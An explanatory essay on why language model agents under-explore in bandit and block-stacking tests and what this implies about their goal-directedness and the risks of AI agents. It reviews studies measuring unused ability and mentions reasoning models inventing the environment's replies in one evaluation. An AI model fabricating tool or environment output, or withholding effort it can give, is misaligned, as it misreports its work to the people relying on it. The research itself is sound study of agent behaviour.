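# What language models' failures to explore imply about their goal-directedness and the risks of AI agents

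## What exploration is and how language models were found to lack it

In the study of decisions, exploration means choosing an action for the information it gives, not only for its immediate reward. Exploitation means choosing the action that looks best on current evidence. Anyone who must choose repeatedly without knowing how good the options are has to divide their choices between the two, and statisticians, economists and computer scientists have studied how to do this since the 1930s.

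Exploration now matters for large language models, the systems behind chatbots, because people increasingly run them as agents, which take an action in some environment, see the result and act again. In simple tests, these agents often settle on an option before gathering enough information to determine whether it is the best one. This might be a sign of weak goal-directedness, which is roughly how far a system uses its resources and abilities to reach a goal, but it might also have a much more mundane cause.

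*A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a commuter who does not know which route to work is fastest. Suppose her usual road takes about 30 minutes, and a side road took 35 on the one morning she tried it. One morning is weak evidence that the side road is slower. She should still stay with her usual road if she changes jobs next week. But if she expects to make this trip for ten years, she would lose very little time by trying the side road on a few more mornings, and what she learns could save her time on thousands of trips.

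### The bandit problem

The multi-armed bandit is a simplified version of the commuter's problem. In the basic version, described in Slivkins's *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019), an agent faces a fixed number of options for a fixed number of rounds. In each round it picks one option and receives a payoff between 0 and 1. Payoffs are random, but each option has a fixed average that the agent does not know. The agent sees only the payoff of the option it picked. The name comes from the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". A gambler facing a row of them wants to find the one that pays best without losing too much along the way. The first serious application was medical trials, since a doctor testing two treatments learns from every patient but wants to give the worse treatment to as few patients as possible.

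An agent's horizon is the number of choices it has left to make, or believes it has left, and its prior is what it believes about the options before it has tried them. Both affect what a sensible agent does, and a small calculation shows how much.

Suppose option A gives a reward of 1 in 60% of rounds and 0 otherwise, and the agent knows this. Option B is new, and the agent considers every success rate from 0 to 100% equally likely, so its best guess is 50%. With one round left, it should take A. With two rounds left, it should take A twice, for an expected total of 1.2. Trying B first would give about 1.13, an average of 0.5 from the first round plus the value of then staying with B after a success, when the estimate for B rises to two thirds, or returning to A after a failure. Trying B first becomes the better choice at four rounds, where it is worth 2.43 and staying with A is worth 2.40.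 An agent that expects three more choices should therefore act differently from one that expects forty, even if they have the same evidence. The prior also matters, because an agent that expects new options to be mostly bad needs a longer horizon before B is worth trying.

The usual measure of performance is regret, the payoff an agent loses compared with always choosing the best option. In symbols, over T rounds,

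R(T) = T · μ(best) − Σ μ(aₜ),

where μ is an option's average payoff, aₜ is the option the agent chose in round t, and the sum runs over all T rounds. Some regret is unavoidable, because the agent has to try inferior options to find out that they are inferior. What matters is how fast it grows. An agent that gets stuck on an inferior option loses the same amount in every round, so its regret grows in proportion to the horizon. A good strategy does far better: its regret grows roughly with the square root of the horizon, so that four times as many rounds bring only about twice the regret.

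### Greedy choice and two better strategies

Greedy choice means always taking the option with the best record so far. It often works in ordinary statistical learning, where the learner only has to generalize from data it already has. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) contrasts that setting with the bandit problem, where the greedy strategy fails because the learner's own decisions determine which payoffs it observes.

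Russo and colleagues give an example of how an agent that always chooses the option with the highest estimated success rate can miss better ones. Three options succeed 90%, 80% and 70% of the time, and the agent initially estimates 50% for each. By chance, it tries the 70% option first and succeeds twice. Its estimate for that option rises above 50% while the other two stay at 50%, so it chooses the 70% option again. With more trials, the estimate settles near the true rate of 70%, which is still higher than 50%, so the agent can keep choosing that option indefinitely without trying the other two.

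The upper confidence bound strategy, or UCB, fixes this by adding a bonus to each option's average and picking the option with the highest total. The bonus shrinks as the agent tries the option more often. Suppose the bonus is 1 divided by the square root of the number of tries. An option with an average of 0.5 over 25 tries scores 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7. An option with an average of 0.4 over only 4 tries scores 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9, so UCB picks it despite its lower average. If it really is worse, further tries will shrink its bonus and UCB will drop it.

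Thompson sampling, which the statistician William Thompson proposed in 1933, uses chance instead of a bonus. The agent starts from a prior and updates it with every result. In each round it draws a success rate for each option at random from its current beliefs and picks the option with the highest draw. Russo and colleagues work through a case in which an agent has seen 600 successes in 1,000 tries of one option, 400 in 1,000 of another, and 2 in 5 of a third. A greedy agent would take the 60% option and probably never leave it. Thompson sampling takes that option in about 82% of rounds and the barely tested third option in about 18%, which equals the probability that this third option is the best. It almost never takes the 40% option, because a thousand tries have all but ruled it out.

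### The 2024 result

*Can large language models explore in-context?* (Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues, 2024) compared OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and Meta's Llama 2 against these strategies. The researchers gave the models no extra training. Each prompt described the problem and listed the results so far. The model named its next choice, and the researchers added the outcome to the prompt and asked again.

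In the main test, the model was in a room with five colored buttons. One button gave a reward with probability 0.6 and the other four with probability 0.4. The prompt correctly stated the horizon, or number of rounds, and said the goal was to get the largest total reward. Most runs lasted 100 rounds.

Small changes of wording can alter what a language model does, so the researchers varied the prompt in five ways. The task was either pressing the buttons or choosing advertisements for a website. The prompt either included a hint about balancing exploration and exploitation or was neutral. It gave past results as a raw list or as a summary with the number of tries and the average for each option. It asked for either a single choice or a set of probabilities, and for either the answer alone or step-by-step reasoning first. These variations made 32 prompts, but GPT-4 was slow and expensive at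 the time, so the researchers tried only ten representative ones on it.

Their main finding concerns suffix failures, runs in which the agent never chooses the best option again after some round. Such a failure is worse than a low score because the agent receives no more evidence about the best option, so a longer run cannot correct the error. With the basic prompt (buttons, no hint, raw list, bare answer), GPT-4 had suffix failures in more than 60% of twenty 500-round runs. An agent that spends 500 rounds on a button that pays off with probability 0.4 can expect about 200 payoffs, compared with about 300 from the best button.

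For the 100-round runs, Krishnamurthy and colleagues counted how often the best button went unchosen in the whole second half.

| Who chose | Runs without the best option in the last 50 rounds |
|---|---|
| GPT-4, basic prompt | 50% |
| GPT-4, hint to explore only | 70% |
| GPT-4, summary of results only | 60% |
| GPT-4, step-by-step reasoning only | 50% |
| GPT-4, all three | 30% |
| GPT-4, all three, with a second reminder to reason | 0% |
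| Greedy choice | 48% |
| UCB | 2% |
| Thompson sampling | 1% |

The greedy program tries each button once. If the best button pays nothing on that try (a 40% chance) and at least one of the other four pays something (an 87% chance), the program never returns to the best button, because that button's average stays at 0 while another's stays above 0. This happens in about 35% of runs, and other unlucky starts account for the rest of the program's failures.

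GPT-4 failed about as often, but not always in the same way. Given only the summary, it chose the button that had done best so far in 99% of rounds, almost exactly as a greedy program would. With the basic prompt, it did so in only 52% of rounds, yet it still stopped choosing the best button in half the runs. Krishnamurthy and colleagues examined GPT-3.5's individual decisions for a flaw that would explain the failures, but could not isolate one.

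The only configuration that succeeded combined GPT-4, the hint, the summary and step-by-step reasoning. It also needed the reminder to reason at the end of the prompt, because GPT-4 did not reliably reason when asked only once. The researchers then ran it 40 times for 200 rounds each, and it stopped choosing the best button in 3% of runs. When they replaced the summary with the raw list and changed nothing else, the figure rose to 12%. Two other GPT-4 configurations avoided suffix failures, but only by choosing all five buttons almost equally often until the end, so they gathered plenty of information without using it.

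Each GPT-4 percentage in the table comes from ten runs, so the gap between 50% and 70% is only two runs and isn't meaningful. The gap between GPT-4 with the basic prompt and UCB is meaningful, and the 500-round runs confirm it. Total reward over 100 rounds would have hidden the problem, because the median run with the basic prompt earned slightly more than the median UCB run. GPT-4 committed to one button early, and in about half the runs it chose the right one. In the other half, it lost more reward the longer the run continued.

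Performance also depended on how noisy the payoffs were. On an easier version, with four buttons and payoff rates of 0.75 and 0.25, GPT-4 mostly behaved like the greedy program, and both did well. Krishnamurthy and colleagues report that another group got GPT-4 and its successor GPT-4o to pass the harder test with a different prompt, which reweighted past results before showing them to the model. Without the reweighting, the failures returned. With both successful prompts, success depended on someone else processing the evidence first. That is easy with five buttons but much harder in a task where the agent rarely meets the same situation twice and a simple table of averages would not help.

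### The same pattern in 2026

The versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tested date from June 2023, and the Llama 2 model was a small one that the researchers had compressed. Newer systems have superseded all three, so these scores don't reliably describe current AI.

Later models still show this pattern, though. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*, Choi, Li and colleagues (2026) had a language model act as a manager, handing a simple arithmetic question to one of two peers in each of 50 rounds. Peer A answered correctly 60% of the time and peer B 50%. The prompt summarized each peer's record and included a note that a peer with very few attempts might be underexplored, but it did not give the number of rounds. The researchers ran the test 30 times each with GPT-4, GPT-5 and Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

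UCB, run for comparison, mostly chose peer A but still tried peer B now and then. The language models chose peer A either nearly 50 times or almost never. They settled on one peer within the first few rounds and stayed with it, and in many runs it was the worse one. GPT-5 explored somewhat more than the other two models but still often settled on a single peer.

This failure is not very serious in this particular setting, because a gap of ten percentage points is hard to detect in 50 rounds. Even if an agent gave each peer 25 questions, the standard error on the difference between them would be about 14 points. An agent that chose the worse peer every time would lose only five correct answers on average. The settings with a larger gap are stronger evidence of a failure to explore. When peer A was right only 10% of the time and peer B 50%, Qwen still gave peer A nearly all the questions in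 many runs, and a lack of data can't explain that.

Choi and colleagues also tried to find the source of the difficulty, using Qwen and peers with success rates of 60% and 40%. With the ordinary prompt, the model ended up favoring the worse peer in 50% of runs. This fell to 23% when the prompt included the UCB formula but left the arithmetic to the model, and to zero when a calculator worked out the scores and the model only had to read them and choose. So the small model could follow a good exploration strategy once the arithmetic was done for it. The researchers did not run this test on GPT-5, so it is unknown whether the same holds for that model.

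In a harder experiment, GPT-5 discussed graduate-level science questions with Qwen and two other small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. The prompt asked each agent to balance exploration and exploitation. GPT-5 consulted Qwen in 294 of 297 interactions. This was defensible at first, because Qwen was the most accurate of the three, at 35%. But the models revised their answers as they talked, and after one round of the trial phase Mistral was right 46% of the time and Qwen 24%. An agent that kept checking its peers could have discovered that Mistral had become more accurate than Qwen.

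Choi and colleagues conclude that insufficient exploration is a "fundamental and structural limitation" of current language model agents, but three models, the newest from 2025, are weak evidence for so general a claim. *Explore or Confirm?* (2026) provides some evidence from later models. It tests agents that take noisy measurements and then make a final pick, and it separates the loss from poor exploration from the loss from poor final selection. GPT-6.1 Sol (September 2026) lost 0.93 through exploration and 0.16 through selection, while Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026) lost 0.70 and 0.38. However, both models ran at their lowest reasoning setting, and the prompt did not mention measurement error. Because step-by-step reasoning mattered so much for GPT-4, these figures may well overstate the problem for the same models at their highest reasoning settings.

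### Three explanations

There are three main explanations for the pattern. The weak-pursuit explanation is that the model could explore more but does not put its full ability into the goal it was given. The mistaken-belief explanation is that the model explores the right amount for a horizon, scoring rule or prior that it wrongly assumes. The ability-limit explanation is that the model cannot keep track of its evidence, or cannot turn what it knows into the right action.

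Which of these explanations is correct matters because concern about AI agents is mostly about systems that pursue a goal persistently and find their own way around obstacles. If models explore too little because they pursue goals weakly, that is somewhat reassuring, and it might remain so even as the models become more capable. If they are acting sensibly on a wrong belief about the task, a sentence in the prompt could remove both the deficit and the reassurance. If they lack an ability, the reassurance lasts only until they gain that ability through training or better memory.

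## Why the same behavior fits several explanations

The three explanations are hard to tell apart because faults in different parts of an agent's decision-making can lead to the same bad action. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides decision-making into the agent's beliefs about its situation, its preferences among outcomes, and the mechanism that turns these into an action. Someone who sees only the action can't tell which part was faulty.

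### One record, three agents

Suppose again that an agent can choose between option A, which gives a reward in 60% of rounds, and option B, which it has never tried. The agent chooses A in all forty rounds, although B is worth trying even when only four rounds remain. At least three very different kinds of agent could make this mistake.

A half-hearted agent knows it has forty rounds and could work out that B is worth trying, but it doesn't bother. It cares only a little about the reward, A gives it enough, and repeating the last answer takes no thought.

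A misinformed agent wants as much reward as possible and reasons perfectly, but in every round it believes that the task is about to end. A is the better choice when three or fewer rounds remain, so the agent keeps choosing A even though the task continues. An agent that knew how many rounds remained but expected new options to be nearly worthless could also keep choosing A.

A clumsy agent wants the reward and knows how long the task is, but it can only choose greedily. Its best guess for B is 50%, so it never tries B.

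Watching these agents for longer would not help, because ten thousand rounds would show A ten thousand times. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) proves the general point. If two possible worlds produce exactly the same records but have different right answers, any method that uses only the records must give each answer with the same probability in both worlds. If it is right 80% of the time in one world, it is right at most 20% of the time in the other. No method can be right more than 50% of the time in both, however many records it has.

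The proof applies to records of behavior observed without intervention, but an intervention can distinguish between the explanations. If someone told all three agents that forty rounds remained, the misinformed agent would try B and the other two would keep choosing A.

### What Armstrong and Mindermann proved

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved something stronger. They were interested in machines that learn what people want by watching them, but the mathematics applies to other agents too. They describe an agent by two things. A reward function R gives the value that the agent places on each action in each situation. A planner p takes a reward function and returns a policy, a rule for what to do in every situation. All of the agent's rationality, biases and blunders are in the planner. The observer knows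 the whole policy π, including what the agent would do in situations that never come up, and looks for a pair that fits:

p(R) = π.

For every policy π and every reward function, some planner turns that reward function into π. To prove this, let the planner ignore the reward function and always return π. An observer who sees only the policy therefore can't rule out any reward function. An agent that always chooses A might want rewards, want to avoid them, or want something unrelated, such as world peace, and be bad at achieving it.

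This seems contrived, since nobody would believe in such a planner. Most of the paper explains why the natural solution, using Occam's razor to choose the simplest pair that fits, doesn't work.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Applying p to R gives π, so no pair that fits can be much simpler than π. But some absurd pairs come very close to that minimum. One has a planner that always returns π and a reward of zero for everything. Another has a planner that picks the action with the highest immediate reward, and a reward of 1 for whatever π does and 0 for anything else. For the agent that always chooses A, the first pair describes it as acting from habit with no goals, and the second describes it as having the single goal of choosing A and always achieving it.

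Reversing signs also weakens the case for the sensible explanation. An agent that seeks rewards with a certain set of biases behaves identically to an agent that wants to avoid rewards but whose planner reverses its goals. Describing the second agent takes only a slightly longer program.

These results assume a reasonable programming language, in which operations like flipping a sign take little code. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible pair is more complex than the absurd ones, so that Occam's razor would favor the absurd ones. They argue for this but don't prove it. A sensible account of a person has to include a lot of detail about biases, such as why an irrelevant number shifts what people will pay for chocolate more than for wine. The conjecture seems plausible, but the main point doesn't depend on it. If the sensible pair and its mirror image are about equally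 simple, simplicity can't even settle whether the agent wants the reward or wants to avoid it.

Yet people constantly infer each other's aims, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share what they call normative assumptions, which are beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behavior. Researchers often assume noisy rationality, which means that an agent usually takes the better action and makes serious mistakes less often than minor ones. This assumption lets them infer an agent's goals, but it misleads them when the agent's mistakes are systematic. If an agent never tries B only because it is wrong about the number of rounds, they could conclude that it dislikes B.

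Looking inside the agent can also help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob, with a hand that only one unlikely hand can beat. Bob has been playing very confidently, and Alice calls his bet. She may want the money and believe, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and believe, based on his confidence, that he has the winning hand. These goals are opposites, but both lead her to call. Someone who could read her decision procedure would see whether it used the cards or Bob's behavior, if they correctly understood what each part of the procedure represented.

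This result is less of a problem for language models than it sounds, because common sense rules out the absurd pairs, such as an agent that hates rewards and keeps collecting them by accident. But common sense doesn't rule out the half-hearted, misinformed or clumsy agent.

Experiments alone don't get around the theorem, because π already includes how the agent would respond to every possible prompt. Suppose an agent starts exploring when a researcher tells it that forty rounds remain. The obvious conclusion, that it had been wrong about how many rounds were left, assumes that the message changed its beliefs but not its aims. Most people would grant that assumption, but every experiment on why models under-explore needs one like it.

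### Whether an under-explorer counts as goal-directed

One response is to stop asking what the agent's real goal is. The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that we are justified in crediting a system with beliefs and goals when doing so helps to predict its behavior, an approach he called the intentional stance. By this standard, the agent that always chooses A is a borderline case. "It wants rewards and thinks the task is short" and "it chooses A" both predict its choices perfectly, but the second doesn't mention goals. The two descriptions make different predictions only when something changes. If A stopped giving rewards and the agent soon switched to B, the description that mentions rewards would be more useful.

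MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned Dennett's idea into a number, which they call maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. For a candidate goal U and an agent with policy π,

MEG(U, π) = max over m of E[ Σ ( log m(d | x) − log(1/n) ) ].

The sum runs over the agent's decisions. At each one, d is the option the agent takes, x is the information it has, and n is the number of options. E is the average over the agent's actual behavior. Each m is a model agent that achieves a certain level of success at U, from the worst possible to the best, and is as random as that level allows. The measure uses the model agent that best predicts the real agent's decisions. The score is how much better this model agent predicts them than a guess that gives every option the same odds.

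MacDermott and colleagues illustrate this with a mouse that can go left or right, with cheese on one side. If the mouse goes toward the cheese 80% of the time, the best model agent also does so 80% of the time. The average log probability of its predictions is −0.50, against −0.69 for a coin flip, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes toward the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options, and a mouse that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because the goal predicts its behavior just as well in reverse. MacDermott and colleagues mention a possible fix, which is to make the score negative for any agent that does worse than chance.

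The agent that takes A forty times can expect 24 rewards. Choosing at random would bring 22, and exploring well would bring more than 24. So its MEG score for the goal of getting rewards is above zero but below the maximum. The score is the same whether the agent is half-hearted, misinformed or clumsy, because MEG measures only behavior.

The score also depends on how the observer describes the task. If the observer treats the forty rounds as separate tasks of three rounds or fewer, always choosing A is the best policy and gets the maximum score. The misinformed agent then counts as fully goal-directed, but so do the other two. MacDermott and colleagues say that a score reflects how much evidence the chosen variables provide, and that a lack of evidence need not mean a lack of goal-directedness. They also warn that two almost identical policies can get very different scores if their first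 moves lead to different situations. This is a particular problem for exploration, because one early choice can determine what the agent sees for the rest of the task.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that judgments of goal-directedness unavoidably depend on the observer. A mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. If it would eat cheese only with olives, it's unclear whether cheese is still what it wants. Each interpretation gives the mouse a different goal and possibly a different goal-directedness score. They conclude that a measure of goal-directedness shows how well a modeling framework fits a system, and can't be taken to show an objective property of the system itself.

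They are also skeptical about looking for goals inside a system. They trained up to 1,000 small networks on one of two tasks, then trained another program to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The program did no better than chance. This is rather weak evidence about language models, though, because the networks were very simple and the program looked at fixed weights. Researchers who look inside language models mostly study activations, the temporary values a model computes as it handles an input.

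The argument about granularity is harder to dismiss. A model told to get the largest total reward might be pursuing that, or a good reward soon, or a sensible-looking answer each time, and these goals call for different amounts of exploration. Still, an attribution that correctly predicts what the model will do when the horizon changes is better than one that doesn't, and prediction is most of what matters for judging the risks of AI agents. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that measures of goal-directedness can be useful if people are open about the assumptions behind them. They also think it could help to estimate an agent's abilities first and then ask how fully it uses them, as Everitt and colleagues proposed in 2025.

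### Combining behavior with what is inside

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tried to separate bad beliefs from weak aims by measuring both a model's behavior and its beliefs. They had GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, move toward a goal on grids ranging from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, with the whole map shown as text at every step. They then trained simple classifiers, called probes, to reconstruct the map from the model's activations. The probes got about 70% of squares right and usually placed the agent and the goal within a square or two of their true positions.

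Arghal and colleagues next counted how many of the model's wrong moves would have been right if the reconstructed map had been the real one. The share was between 42% and 74%, depending on grid size. It was as high as 88% in grids with few walls and fell to 37% in full mazes. They conclude that inaccurate internal maps account for a substantial fraction of the failures, which would mean that the agent failed in those cases because it was misinformed.

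This is a sensible method, but the percentages may be too high. There are only four possible moves, so a wrong map will make some wrong moves look right by chance. The model's moves also fitted the true map better than the reconstructed one (97% versus 90% on the smallest grids), which suggests that the probes missed some information the model had.

Some errors seemed to have a different source. When the researchers put a useless key in the grid, 75% of the model's wrong moves were toward the key. Perhaps it had learned from games that keys are worth having. That could be a mistaken belief about the task or a preference for keys unrelated to the task, and it is hard to tell which, even with the probes.

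The experiment also leaves out exploration, because Arghal and colleagues showed the model the whole map. They did this partly to avoid the trade-off between exploring and exploiting. They had noticed that even the best language models do badly when they see only part of a grid, often revisiting the same places, and that it is then hard to tell a lack of ability from a lack of goal-directedness. In later work with the same model, Okcu and colleagues split the loss from a bad move into a part due to uncertainty and a part due to acting against the model's own beliefs, but the model could again see the whole map.

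### People as a check

Human behavior is a useful test of any argument that infers weak goals from poor exploration, because people clearly have goals. In *Comparing Exploration—Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared people and language models on two bandit problems. In the easier one, 45 people each played twenty games of ten rounds, with two options whose average payoffs stayed fixed. In the harder one, 31 people played 300 rounds with four options whose payoffs drifted, so a bad option could later become the best. The models received the same information in text form, including the number of rounds and the instruction to maximize total reward.

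Differences were small in the easier task. People had an average regret of 11.3 points, the models had between 10.9 and 19.7, and UCB had 14.7. In the harder task, people averaged 1,509 and UCB 2,308. The models did much worse than people unless they reasoned before answering:

| Model | Regret with little or no reasoning | Regret with more reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 3,599 | 2,473 |
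| o3-mini | 3,064 | 1,804 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3,686 | 1,504 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2,551 | 1,551 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3,089 | 1,678 |

Each model's figure comes from only 15 runs, so the best models matched people only to within a few hundred points. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones have superseded them. More important here, a model that can cut its regret by more than half when asked to think out loud already had some ability it wasn't using. Whether its earlier performance shows weak pursuit of the goal or limited ability depends on whether reasoning counts as effort the model withheld or as a tool it lacked.

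Zhang and colleagues also estimated how much each agent favors options because they are uncertain, as UCB does with its bonus. In the harder task, the estimate was 0.88 for people and negative for every model, from −2.5 to −10.5. A negative estimate doesn't necessarily mean that a model avoided uncertain options, because UCB scored −10.0 despite its bonus.

The likely reason is that the estimate assumes every agent tracks the drifting payoffs with one particular statistical formula, which UCB doesn't use. Zhang and colleagues checked that the method works well on simulated agents that fit its assumptions. This is a practical example of the problem Armstrong and Mindermann describe. We can infer an agent's preferences from its choices once we assume how it learns and decides, but a wrong assumption can reverse the result. Even on the easier kind of task, o3-mini with more reasoning favored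 uncertain options more than people did, yet it counted as an under-explorer on a different measure in the same paper.

People don't always explore well either. The estimate of 0.88 is an average, and individuals varied widely (standard deviation 0.85). If the estimates follow a bell curve, as the method assumes, about 15% of people steered away from uncertain options. When Zhang and colleagues left out people's tendency to repeat their last choice, the average fell to 0.16, which would put the share at around 42%. The exact share is clearly not reliable, but some of these volunteers probably explored less than they should have, even though their pay depended on their points.

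Zhang and colleagues also cite a 2022 experiment by Smith and colleagues that linked lower levels of directed exploration to greater anxiety and depression. Depression often reduces motivation, so weak pursuit of the goal could partly explain that link.

So under-exploring doesn't show that an agent has no goals, since some of those volunteers under-explored too and presumably had goals. It may still be a sign that the agent doesn't fully pursue its goals. To find out, researchers have to change something and observe the effect.

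### Interventions and what they would show

The table gives five changes that researchers can make and what each explanation predicts if it is the only one at work.

| Change | Weak pursuit | Mistaken belief | Ability limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| State the horizon, and vary it | Little change | More exploration when the stated horizon is longer, if the horizon was the error | Little change, unless the model can turn the number into a plan |
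| Urge effort | More exploration | No change, unless the urging alters beliefs about the task | Little change, unless it leads to longer reasoning |
| Use neutral labels for the options | No change | A change, if the old labels suggested which option was good | No change |
| Summarize the history | Little change, unless the model was avoiding the work | Little change, if the error was about the horizon or the scoring | Better choices, if keeping track was the problem |
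| Train on exploration tasks | Gains that spread to unrelated goals | Gains on similar tasks, errors when the horizon or payoffs differ | Gains on tasks that need the same skill |

Neutral labels give the cleanest test, since only the mistaken-belief explanation predicts that they would change the model's behavior. Stating the number of rounds is nearly as good a test. Krishnamurthy and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues already did this, and many of their models still explored badly. Not knowing the number of rounds can't explain those failures, although the models may have ignored it or had some other wrong belief about the task.

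Telling a model to try hard tests both its commitment to the goal and its ability. A model that responds with three pages of reasoning may be more committed, or it may just have more room to do the arithmetic. To separate these, researchers could fix the amount of reasoning and vary only the encouragement. Giving a model a summary of its results has a similar problem, because it helps both a model that can't keep track of them and one that could but doesn't. Researchers could instead offer a reward for accurate totals from the raw list. If the model then produces them, it already had the ability.

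Training is the least informative of the five if researchers look only at whether performance improves, because all three explanations predict that it will. The explanations differ in where they predict the gains will carry over. Researchers also learn very little about causes when they change several things at once. In the one prompt that got GPT-4 to explore well in 2024, the hint could have corrected a belief about what the task called for, the summary could have made up for poor record-keeping, and the step-by-step reasoning could have made the model try harder.

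## Whether models use the abilities they have

The weak-pursuit explanation implies that a model that explores too little could do better with abilities it already has. Testing this requires measuring both what the model can do and what it does. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea et al., 2025) measured both for eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and its results are the best evidence that models leave some of their ability unused.

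Their measure of goal-directedness, unlike MEG, can give a perfect score to a model that does badly only because it lacks an ability.

### Measuring unused ability

The score compares a model's performance with two reference points:

GD = (E[R] − E[R₀]) / (E[R*] − E[R₀])

R is the return, or total reward, that the model gets. R₀ is the return from choosing actions at random, and R* is the return the model would get if it fully used its relevant abilities. E is the average over many runs. A score of 1 means the model does as well as its abilities allow, and a score of 0 means it does no better than chance. A score above 1 would mean the researchers had underestimated its abilities.

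Suppose the task is to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, and random pairs average 15 cm. Model X is good at measuring blocks, and if it fully used that ability, its towers would average 16.8 cm. They actually average 16.2 cm, which is 1.2 cm of a possible 1.8 cm improvement over random, so its score is 0.67. Model Y is worse at measuring and could average at most 16 cm, but it achieves that, so its score is 1. Model Y is therefore more goal-directed, even though its towers are shorter.

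R* is hard to find because nobody can observe a model making full use of its abilities. Everitt and colleagues estimated it by splitting each task into subtasks, testing the model on each subtask alone, and calculating how well it would do on the full task if it performed each subtask as well as it did alone.

### The block-stacking tasks

All the tasks take place in a simple text world with three, four or five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm tall. A model can measure a block any number of times, but the readings are noisy, with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height, so a 9 cm block will usually read between 8.1 and 9.9 cm. The instructions state that readings may be noisy, that repeated measurements give a better estimate of the true height, and that there is no limit on the number of measurements.

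| Task | What the model has to do | Abilities tested separately |
|---|---|---|
| Information Gathering | Find the two tallest blocks by measuring, then stack them | Estimating a block's height |
| Cognitive Effort | Split blocks of known height into two towers, with the lower one as tall as possible | Listing arrangements, working out their heights, picking the best |
| Plan and Execute | Solve the same problem, then build the towers | The same three, plus building a specified arrangement |
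| Combined | Do all of this without knowing the heights at the start | All of the above |

The building step includes obstacles. In the Plan and Execute task, each action has a 20% chance of turning into a random one, and each update has a 20% chance of containing an irrelevant Wikipedia passage.

Information Gathering, the task closest to exploration, shows how the calculation works. The researchers first asked each model to find the height of a single block and recorded its errors. They then simulated the full task 10,000 times. In each simulation, they added an error from the model's record to the true height of each block in a set, and assumed that the model would stack the two blocks that now seemed tallest.

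If the true heights are 9.0, 8.5, 8.0 and 6.0 cm and the errors are −0.2, −0.4, +0.3 and +0.1 cm, the estimates are 8.8, 8.1, 8.3 and 6.1 cm. The simulated model then stacks the first and third blocks and gets 17.0 cm, while the best possible tower is 17.5 cm. The average over all the simulations is R*, which already allows for the model's imperfect measuring.

Each of the eight models did every task and subtask 30 times with each number of blocks, in March and April 2025. The oldest was GPT-3.5 Turbo and the newest was Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet; newer systems have since superseded all eight. The researchers also tried models trained to reason at length before answering, but these often made up the environment's replies instead of waiting for them, which made systematic testing difficult.

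### Fewer measurements in larger tasks

Most of the models scored below 1 on at least some tasks, and the shortfall was clearest on the two that required measuring. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to 1. They seemed to fall slightly short on the measuring tasks, but the gap was too small to be sure.

The number of measurements explains much of this. Every model took significantly fewer readings per block when measuring was the first step of a larger task than when finding a height was the whole task. In one Combined run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each and got 9.65, 5.26, 10.17, 10.29 and 11.32 cm. It wrote that it should probably measure each block several times but would proceed for now, and then built a suboptimal pair of towers. A single reading of a 10 cm block is typically off by about 1 cm, so these readings could identify the shortest block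 but couldn't reliably rank the other four.

Language models often do worse as the text they have to keep track of gets longer, which could have explained the result. Everitt and colleagues tested this on the Gemini models by giving them the subtasks one at a time in a single conversation, asking for the height of block a, then block b and so on, and finally for the towers. The conversation was at least as long as in the full task, but the models generally did better than on the full task, and often about as well as when they did the subtasks separately. The main exception was Gemini 1.5 Flash, which got worse in some of the longer conversations.

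The models also ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. The order was similar on two simpler tests of persistence, which measured whether a model would rebuild a tower that kept falling down (though the Gemini models didn't fit the pattern here) and the median number of times it measured a single block. Raw performance didn't follow this order closely. Everitt and colleagues take the consistent order as a sign that goal-directedness is a fairly stable property of a model. That is plausible, but all four tasks involve the same blocks and share several subtasks, so some consistency is to be expected.

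### Other reasons for a low score

Taking fewer readings is sometimes reasonable. Every extra reading helps someone who has to report a block's height, but someone who only needs the two tallest blocks can ignore one that reads 6 cm when two others read 9 cm. In an Information Gathering run with four blocks, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, measured the two that seemed tallest three more times each, and built the best possible tower. Its average of 2.5 readings per block was low, but it took the extra ones where they mattered. Everitt and colleagues reply that fewer readings might have been justified if the models had still arranged the blocks optimally, but most did not. This is a fair answer, and the goal-directedness score depends only on the towers, so it doesn't penalize efficient measuring.

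A more serious problem is that the full task requires some planning that the subtasks don't. When the only instruction is to find the height of block c, accuracy is clearly what matters. In the full task, the model has to work out that a good tower depends on accurate heights, and then decide how accurate they need to be. A model could fail at this even if it were strongly directed toward building a tall tower.

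Everitt and colleagues looked for this problem in their logs and found that the models nearly always had the right general idea, such as measuring the blocks before comparing arrangements. However, in every task except Information Gathering, the researchers had to add a nudge before the models reliably understood that their first arrangement might not be the best. In the test of conversation length, leading a model through the subtasks kept the conversation long but also told the model what to do next. The models improved, which shows that length wasn't the main problem, but they could have been either unwilling to measure more or just bad at setting themselves that subgoal.

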